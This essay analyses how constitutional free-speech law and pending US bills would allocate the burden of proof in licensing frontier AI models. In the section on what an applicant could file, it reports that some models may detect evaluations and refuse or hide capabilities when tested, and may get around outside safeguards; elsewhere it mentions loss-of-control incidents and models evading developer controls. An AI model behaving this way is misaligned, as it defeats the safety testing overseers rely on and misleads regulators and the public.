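The Supreme Court relaxed the *Freedman* safeguards for business licenses in *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990). Dallas required licenses for "sexually oriented businesses", including adult bookstores and theaters. The police chief had 30 days to approve an application but could not do so until health, fire and building officials had inspected the premises, and those officials had no deadline. The Court held that Dallas could not enforce the licensing requirement against businesses engaged in speech, because the city had provided neither an effective time limit nor prompt review in court.

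But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor concluded that Dallas did not have to go to court to refuse a license, or bear the burden of proof in a court case. City officials checked an applicant's general qualifications and did not judge any book or film. Applicants also had their whole business at stake, so they were more likely to sue than a distributor who had lost one film. Only three justices supported this part of her opinion, and three others would have kept the burden on the city.

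O'Connor's point about incentives applies to most frontier developers, which are unlikely to give up a product worth billions of dollars to avoid a lawsuit, though a start-up running out of money might. Whether her point about content applies depends on what the agency examines. Checking how a developer stores its model's weights doesn't involve judging content, but an agency that reads the model's answers to decide whether the public may see them is acting much more like a film censor.

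The leading case on permits unrelated to content is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Campaigners for legalizing marijuana wanted to hold rallies in Chicago's parks. The Park District required a permit for any event with more than 50 people, had at most 28 days to decide, and could refuse only on 13 listed grounds. The Court unanimously held that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply, because soccer players needed a permit as well as political activists and none of the grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say. The rules still had to be clear enough to guide officials and to let a court review their decisions.

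One of Chicago's grounds for refusal was an unreasonable danger to health or safety, and an AI agency would certainly quote it. But a rally endangers people because of the size of the crowd, whatever the speakers say, while a chatbot that teaches someone to culture a pathogen creates danger through what its words mean. Refusing a license because of that second kind of danger looks "content-based", meaning that the refusal depends on what someone communicates. Refusing one because thieves could easily copy the model's weights would be content-neutral.

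Even under a content-neutral law, the government has to justify the license requirement as a whole. In 2014, an appeals court struck down a 100-question history test for tour guides in Washington, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Licensing Requirements*. An AI statute could lawfully make each developer prove its own case, but if someone challenged the statute, the government would still have to show that it served an important purpose, and preventing mass-casualty attacks would easily count as one.

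### Whether a model is speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether computer code or the output of an AI model is speech. Developers and regulators therefore rely on cases about encryption software, social media and chatbots.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a mathematician challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. He argued that this was a prior restraint, and the trial court agreed that his source code was speech. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and Mark and Scher read it narrowly. In their view, Snuffle deserved protection because its author used it to communicate with other researchers. They distinguish training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, from a model's weights, which only instruct a machine.

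In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way to exchange ideas about programming. But the court also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A developer can therefore cite *Junger* to argue that the First Amendment applies, and the agency can cite it to argue that a model able to break into a power station is dangerous because of what it does. According to Mark and Scher, courts since *Bernstein* have often upheld restrictions on software as content-neutral.

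*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and design its guardrails. (By September he was working for NetChoice, the trade group that brought the case.)

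The comparison is strongest for guardrails. A company that decides its model will discuss suicide only in a supportive way is plainly making a judgment about what to say. Guardrails are also what a safety agency would most want to control. The comparison is weaker for a particular answer, which the company neither wrote nor foresaw. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this problem in *Moody* when she asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

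Lower courts are still deciding how far *Moody* extends. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticizes an August ruling from San Jose. By its account, the ruling protects a platform's decision to block content but not its decision to recommend content. If courts treated chatbots the same way, the First Amendment might protect a model's refusals more than its answers.

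The best-known ruling on model outputs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. According to Courthouse News, she said the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

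The judge left open whether chatbot output is speech, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* correctly says, though some reports treated her decision as a ruling that it is not. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The law firm note Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts it with a Georgia state court ruling, which suggested that such output could be expressive.

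Opponents of First Amendment protection for chatbot output rely mostly on intent. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that a language model generates text by statistical methods, without intending to express anything. The mother's lawyers also cited an appeals court's remark that a supposedly talking cat had no free speech rights. The company replied that the remark came from a humorous footnote and did not address the rights of listeners, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*.

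The company had the stronger argument in that exchange. Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda even if its authors have no First Amendment rights, so the speaker's status does not settle the matter. EFF, a digital rights group, adds that a chatbot's output often reflects its user's instructions. EFF accepts that the government can regulate chatbots if the rules are tailored to the harm.

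More rulings are likely. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to make people appear naked. Masnick and Gellis have no sympathy for the tools but think the law is far too broad (*Strict scrutiny*). The Minnesota case is closer to licensing because it concerns a ban on a product, while the widow is suing over harm that has already happened.

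Courts may well protect some parts of AI development and not others. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive but that neither extreme answer is right.

### Training, weights, access and research

An AI statute could require a license for any of four activities, and the free speech claim is different for each.

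**Training** has the weakest claim because it is a computation inside a data center that communicates no message to anyone. A developer could answer that the government may not avoid the First Amendment by regulating the materials of speech, citing *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. But a license requirement for training runs above 10^26 operations would apply regardless of the model's later output, so a court would probably follow *Thomas*. The developer's claim would be much stronger if the agency denied a license because it disliked the political views in the training data.

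**Releasing the weights** is harder to classify. A developer that posts weights online is publishing them, and researchers study and modify them much as cryptographers studied Snuffle. Mark and Scher instead compare weights to object code, the version of a program that machines read, and think the First Amendment probably does not protect them. Even if it does, an agency that refused a license because anyone could remove the safeguards and use the model to attack computers would be objecting to what the weights do. The government has the better argument, but it could lose if the agency's real objection were to information the model might give people.

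With hosted access, customers use a model on the developer's servers. The First Amendment claim is strongest when customers use the model for text, because they have their own right to receive it. If the agency refuses a license because it considers the model's answers too dangerous to read, it is doing something close to what Maryland's film censors did. The claim is weaker when the model acts as an agent, making purchases or running code on a customer's computer. Most frontier models now produce text and act as agents, so one refusal might rest partly on speech and partly on conduct.

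Publishing research has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. A scientific paper is speech even if it describes how to train a dangerous model. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the decision as letting the government block publication only if it threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They know of one judge who found the danger great enough, in a 1979 case about a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after another newspaper published similar information. An agency that required a license for AI papers would need evidence at least that strong for each paper it blocked, and would probably lose most of its cases.

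| Activity | Free speech claim | Who would probably have the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a computing threshold | Weak | Applicant |
| Releasing weights | Uncertain | Applicant, if the agency objects to what the model can do |
| Hosted access | Fairly strong for text, weaker for actions | Agency on the content of answers, applicant on the rest |
| Publishing research | Very strong | Government, with an unusually heavy burden |

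### How each answer changes the burden

If courts decide that a model license has nothing to do with speech or is content-neutral, Congress can make the applicant prove that the model is safe.

If courts treat the license as censorship, the agency must prove its case to a judge, and showing that the model is "unsafe" would not be enough. Maryland's censors could try to prove that a film was obscene, and obscenity is a recognized category of unprotected speech, but dangerous AI output is not. For output outside the existing categories, the government would normally have to pass "strict scrutiny", which means showing that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

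The government can sometimes meet this burden with a prediction. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organizations, although the government had not shown that those organizations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a similar argument would work for AI models that could help people make biological weapons. They are less sure it would work for the risk that humans lose control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

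The remaining possibility is to split the burden by issue. Suppose an agency refuses a start-up's first license for hosted access because the company stores its weights carelessly and its chatbot gives beginners too much help with pathogens. Suppose also that the evidence on each point is evenly balanced.

| Burden of proof | Careless storage | Dangerous answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the applicant | Agency wins | Agency wins | Refusal |
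| All on the agency | Applicant wins | Applicant wins | License |
| Split by issue | Agency wins | Applicant wins | Refusal until the start-up fixes its storage |

Splitting the burden seems the most sensible reading of the cases, since it follows both *Konigsberg* and O'Connor's opinion in *FW/PBS*. The developer could have the burden of production, which would require it to file thorough tests, while the agency kept the burden of persuasion on what the model communicates. This split could also resolve a tension in Mark and Scher's proposal. They want companies to demonstrate safety before release, but they also list a government burden to justify any denial among the safeguards that a speech license needs.

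The developer and the agency would still disagree about which category each issue falls into. If a model writes a working program that shuts down a water plant, the developer will say the program is text and the agency will say it is a weapon. In case the agency loses some of these disputes, Congress could put the burden on the applicant but add that, if a court finds this unconstitutional for any ground of refusal, the agency must prove that ground in court within a fixed number of days. The rest of the licensing system could then continue to operate.

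## Pending AI bills: what a first-time applicant would have to prove, and to whom

By the first week of December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to choose from. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on whether a developer would need approval before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval, so it would be a licensing law in the APA's sense. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, would require no license for a model and would make the government justify any order to stop one. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, falls between the two.

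### Approval before release

If a statute required approval but mentioned neither the burden of proof nor a hearing on the record, the default rules would give a first-time applicant the whole burden and probably only a decision on written submissions. The same defaults would fill any gaps in older proposals of this kind, such as the pre-deployment review in Senators Mitt Romney and Jack Reed's 2024 bill (S. 5616) and the model permitting acts that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted in 2024 and 2025.

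Under MONITOR, private evaluators called independent verification organizations would run the tests instead of the government. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for regulation. An applicant would probably have to persuade an evaluator before it could persuade the agency, and the evaluator's report could easily decide the case.

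The July FRONTIER Act also uses private evaluators, and its timetable would suit a license application. A very large developer has 14 days after receiving an assessment to describe how it will fix any problems. The evaluator then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are enough, and the developer must report to the government within 30 days of the assessment. An applicant with the same right to respond could point out that the evaluator had tested the wrong version of its model, and the correction would be in the file for any later court review.

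But a private evaluator is not a federal agency, so the APA gives the developer no rights against it. The developer would want the agency to make the final decision and to explain why it accepted the evaluator's findings. Leaving the final decision to the agency also has constitutional support. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let the FCC rely on a private company's financial projections because the FCC still made the final decision.

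Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous one. The developer would have the burden of proof if the final text required it to show that it met the standards before release, but the Secretary would have it if the developer could release the model unless the Secretary blocked it. The developer would at least have easy access to the people it had to convince, and could clear up many misunderstandings before they led to a refusal.

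The sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A developer can learn little from that phrase, because the Due Process Clause would apply anyway if the developer had a protected interest, and outside speech cases the Clause generally lets Congress put the burden of proof on either side.

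Hashim and colleagues note that the Secretary's emergency power under SAFE would begin almost immediately, while most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Secretary could therefore order a developer to stop before the developer had any federal standards to meet.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Proof of safety would not help a developer whose model fell within the ban, so the dispute would be about whether the model was superintelligent. If the government sought a penalty, it would ordinarily have to prove that the ban covered the model. If the law also required a permit for models that fell short of superintelligence, an applicant might have to prove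 that its model was not superintelligent, which would be difficult if the model was very capable.

A developer might also have to apply twice, because none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws and a state could add its own license. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from making their own approval a condition of a model's release. The federal APA does not govern state agencies, so an applicant refused by a state would have to rely on state law and the Fourteenth Amendment.

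### A hearing at which the government has the burden

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers training and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could issue an order to a newcomer that has never sold anything.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain that decision in writing. After receiving the order, the developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and bears "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order".

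If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1 and the developer waits until March 11 to ask for a hearing, the decision is due by April 10. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one, which needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding based on current facts.

This is much better than what a refused license applicant gets by default. Section 8 grants advance access to an agency's material, which the Supreme Court refused to LTV, the bankrupt steel company. The deadlines are also short enough for a product that quickly becomes outdated.

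The bill requires the Secretary to support the order with only "adequate evidence", a phrase it does not define. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this "the burden of justifying the order", which makes it sound heavier than it is. In federal contracting rules, "adequate evidence" is the standard for suspending a contractor and means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Debarment, a longer exclusion, requires a preponderance of the evidence. If a court applied the suspension standard to the bill, the Secretary could win with a case that was less than 50% likely to be right.

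A developer could then be subject to an emergency order on evidence that would win an applicant a license. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a model presents the risk described in the statute. An applicant that had to disprove the risk by a preponderance of the evidence would get its license, because a 60% chance that the risk is absent meets that standard. But the 40% chance that the risk is present might be "adequate evidence" for an emergency order.

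The word "imminent" may not limit the Secretary much either. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those include help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's control. Read literally, the definition would cover a present risk of an attack two years away. The developer would answer that Congress chose the word "imminent" for a reason and put the power in a section about emergencies. A court might well agree, but the drafters could settle this by requiring that the harm itself be likely soon.

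The developer also has to make its case to the department that issued the order. The Secretary decides the case and can choose the hearing officer, who need not be an administrative law judge. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on constitutional grounds, so if the Secretary let a provisional order lapse on the 45th day, no court would ever decide whether the statute had allowed it. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits the harm.

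After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., with appeals going to the D.C. Circuit. The Ninth Circuit's *Foss* decision therefore would not be binding, even for a California developer. The court would review whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not decide for itself whether the model was dangerous.

### When the developer has to ask permission after all

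A developer that fixes its model may end up in an applicant's position, because an order also covers later versions made by changing the model's weights, unless the order provides otherwise. A company that trained its model to refuse the dangerous requests could not release the improved version just because it believed the problem was gone. It would have to ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

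Section 8 helps by requiring each order to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. But the clause that puts the burden on the Secretary applies only to the hearing on a provisional order, not to a renewal or a request to lift an order. A developer asking to have an order lifted is seeking a change in its legal position, so under the usual rule it would have to prove that the fix worked. Congress could extend the Secretary's burden to renewals fairly easily, since the Secretary must already make a new finding each time.

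The July text does require one kind of license, for private evaluators. Existing evaluators would be first-time applicants, however much testing they had already done. The government could license an evaluator only after finding that it "has demonstrated its independence" from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. That wording puts the burden of proof on the applicant. But an evaluator can't fully ensure that models reach that level, because the developer decides whether to make the recommended fixes.

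The bill treats licensed evaluators somewhat better than applicants. Before revoking a license, the government must find, for example, that the evaluator failed to follow its plan or that its methods have become obsolete. But if models the evaluator verified turn out to be inadequately safe, it loses its license unless it shows that it spotted the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer ignored them. The drafters thus put the burden of proof on evaluators seeking a license, and on the government when it orders a developer to stop.

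### Why a refusal and an order to stop might differ

The usual legal explanation is that the burden falls on whoever wants to change the existing position, but that doesn't explain why Congress should choose one starting position over the other. There are practical reasons to treat the two decisions differently.

When a developer first applies, the agency may know almost nothing about the model except what the developer has told it. An order to stop normally follows an incident, a failed test or an outside warning, so the government should have specific evidence and can reasonably be asked to present it. An order also disrupts hospitals, software companies and other customers who already depend on the model, while refusing a first license disappoints people who might have used it.

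The government can issue an order without an application, so it also chooses the target. An official who dislikes a company could single it out during a commercial dispute. Requiring evidence makes that harder. The July bill addresses the same worry by making section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, as it did with Anthropic in June. But this limit covers only actions based on that kind of risk, and officials might cite a different reason.

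The argument for protecting released models has limits. A model on sale can do harm during a hearing, which supports letting the government act temporarily on weaker evidence. Once a model's weights are published, a later order is nearly useless, so a refusal before publication may be the government's only effective decision. It makes sense to demand more proof from a developer that plans to publish weights than from one that will keep the model on its own servers and can shut it off.

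The two systems differ most for models that nobody understands well.

| Evidence about a model | License requiring the applicant to prove safety | Emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests find no serious danger | Approval | No order |
| Nobody has tested whether it can help make a biological weapon | Refusal | Probably no order, because the Secretary has no evidence |
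| Credible experts are evenly split on whether it presents a catastrophic risk | Refusal | Possibly an order, if "adequate evidence" means less than a preponderance |
| Good tests show that it gives novices serious help with a weapon | Refusal | Probably an order |

The second row shows the main weakness of relying on emergency orders. If a developer does not look for a danger, the government may have no evidence to present to a hearing officer. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring safety frameworks, incident reports and, for the largest developers, outside assessments. A small developer with a capable new model would have fewer of these duties.

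Other proposals also rely on stopping models after release. A House bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft under which the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Safety advocates objected that these limits would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI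 safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

They object mainly to the threshold. If the government may act only when 50 people are in imminent danger, many worrying models will stay on sale whichever side has the burden of proof.

If the final law let Commerce block models but left out the July bill's hearing clause, it would not expressly place the burden of proof on the Secretary or give a developer the right to see the government's evidence before a final decision. The developer would have to argue for access to that evidence under *Ralls* and *Hesai*, which help a newcomer less than a company with a model already on sale.

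### What an applicant could file in 2026

A developer that had to prove safety today could file results from capability evaluations, reports by outsiders and a written argument that ties the evidence together.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. They are better at proving danger than safety. Completing a simulated attack on a power company shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions, more time or a more skilled user.

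Tests of safeguards have a similar problem. Suppose evaluators make 500 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and all of them fail. By the same calculation as for a drug trial with no deaths, this is good evidence that fewer than about six in a thousand such attempts would work. But a 0.6% success rate would still produce 6,000 successes if the public made a million attempts. Real attackers also learn from one another, so once one finds a method that works, the next thousand attempts may all succeed.

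The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. Evaluators have found signs that some models can detect when they are being tested. A model might then refuse a dangerous request because it recognizes the test, or hide an ability that its developer is trying to measure. More tests of the same kind would not help, since the model could recognize those too.

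An applicant can respond by making its tests look more like real work and comparing the results with records of how people use the model. A newcomer has no such records, but it might offer a limited release to vetted customers to gather some evidence before asking for approval to serve the public. It could also rely more on safeguards outside the model. Neither a separate filter that blocks certain answers nor a limit on which computers the model can reach depends on whether the model treats the situation as a test. It is easier to prove that these safeguards work than that the model behaves well, although a capable enough model might find a way around them.

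Outside assessors can confirm that a developer ran its tests properly and did not leave out bad results, but they can't find dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that hoped for another contract might still hesitate to recommend a refusal. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not have that reason to be lenient, but there might be too few experts among them to test every model thoroughly.

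A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI described its use of safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. For a license application, the developer might claim that its model will not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It would support that claim by showing that a filter catches dangerous requests, that users cannot remove the filter, and that thieves are unlikely to get the weights.

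A safety case helps the agency find the weak point in the developer's argument. If the agency doubts only the filter, the developer can run more tests on just the filter. A safety case also shows how small doubts add up. If an argument needs three independent claims to be true and the agency is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 86% sure of the conclusion. With ten such claims, the figure falls to about 60%, which would satisfy the preponderance standard but not a clear and convincing standard of 75%.

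A developer can strengthen its case with a second argument that does not depend on the first. Suppose the agency is 80% sure that the model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, and 80% sure that a filter would block the help anyway. If the two arguments are independent, there is a 4% chance that both are wrong. The agency should check whether they are independent, because a developer that tested its model's knowledge badly may have tested its filter badly too.

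### Proving safety or proving precautions

None of this evidence can prove that a frontier model is safe in every use. Congress therefore has to decide whether developers must prove that a model is safe, under some definition of acceptable risk, or that they ran certain tests and installed certain safeguards.

A licensing law could borrow a definition from the July FRONTIER Act, which treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This resembles the way the FDA judges drugs, but the numbers are much less certain. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion a year in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion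 a year and the model fails. Experts could defend either probability in good faith, so an applicant that had to prove the lower one would probably lose.

This definition could also be hard on a newcomer. If customers can already buy several similar models, one more may add only $50 million in benefits. On the same assumptions, the new model would fail if it raised the yearly chance of disaster by more than 1 in 20,000. The newcomer would answer that attackers can already use the other models, so its own adds little risk. An agency that compares a model's benefits with what is already on the market should compare its risks the same way.

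A list of tests and safeguards is much easier to apply because the developer knows what to file, the agency can check the filing quickly, and a court can tell whether the agency made a mistake. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, seemed to mean something like this when she said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework".

One objection is that a dangerous model can pass every test on the list. Developers may train their models to do well on those tests, and a list written in 2027 may not cover what models learn to do in 2028. If an agency could refuse a license only for a missing item, it would have to approve a model even if its own staff had discovered a new danger.

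Congress could deal with this by dividing the burden of proof. The applicant would have to prove that it had run the required tests, met the limits and installed the safeguards. If it did, the agency would have to grant the license unless it proved a specific remaining danger. A vague fear that the tests had missed something would not be enough. Developers and the public would both be better off if the agency updated its list every few months than if the list stayed the same for years. But an agency with few experts might not be able to prove a real new danger in time.

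### The argument over who should have the burden

The best-known reason to put the burden on developers is that they have the information. The advocacy group ARI and its allies wrote to Senate leaders in September that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). An agency can hardly prove a model is dangerous if it does not know what happened inside the company.

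This is a strong argument for making developers hand over their evidence, but a weaker one for ruling against them whenever the evidence is evenly balanced. Once the agency has the model, the test results and the incident records, the developer's information advantage is much smaller. The government may even know more about some questions, such as which hostile groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon. It would be unfair to make an applicant disprove a claim that depends on secret intelligence it cannot see.

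Incentives are a better reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer will pay for research that reduces uncertainty if uncertainty leads to refusal, but if it leads to approval, the developer may prefer not to run a test that could only hurt its application. The developer also chooses how powerful a model to build and profits from it, while other people would bear most of the harm from a mass-casualty attack. The developer could not pay for all of that harm even if every victim won in court.

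The opposing case is that officials may refuse too many models. If the agency approves a model that later causes a disaster, everyone will know who signed the license, but if it refuses one that would have helped engineers protect hospitals from hackers, the hospitals will never find out. Officials can easily avoid blame if they can refuse a license simply because the applicant has not proved enough. Requiring the agency to state what further evidence would persuade it would help, since it would then have to defend a specific demand.

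A heavy burden of proof would hurt new entrants most. Suppose an application with full testing costs $30 million. That is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion, but 30% of the funds of a start-up with $100 million. The large company can also show the agency years of experience with earlier models, and it may welcome a burden that keeps competitors out.

The FRONTIER Act protects smaller companies by adding duties as they grow. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years has to hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments. Tying duties to company size makes less sense for a license, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Congress could instead make the proof less expensive for newcomers, without accepting more dangerous models, by paying for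 some of their tests or letting them use government computers and evaluators.

It seems reasonable to make a first-time applicant bear the burden of proof for what it controls, including its tests, safeguards and security. The case for making it disprove every other danger is weaker, particularly if the agency has full access to the model. People who think one mistake could kill millions will want the applicant to bear that burden too, and the argument from incentives partly supports them. They should acknowledge that this would probably keep some safe models off the market because nobody can prove them safe.

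Any of these choices can fail if the agency is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework that would require a government evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The requirement would then be only as effective as the evaluators' staffing and tools allowed. If developers had to wait for a decision instead, a start-up could run out of money. Congress could let a developer whose decision was overdue serve a limited group of vetted customers until the agency ruled. That would bring in some revenue without releasing an unreviewed model to everyone, but it would not work for published weights, which nobody can limit to a small group for long.
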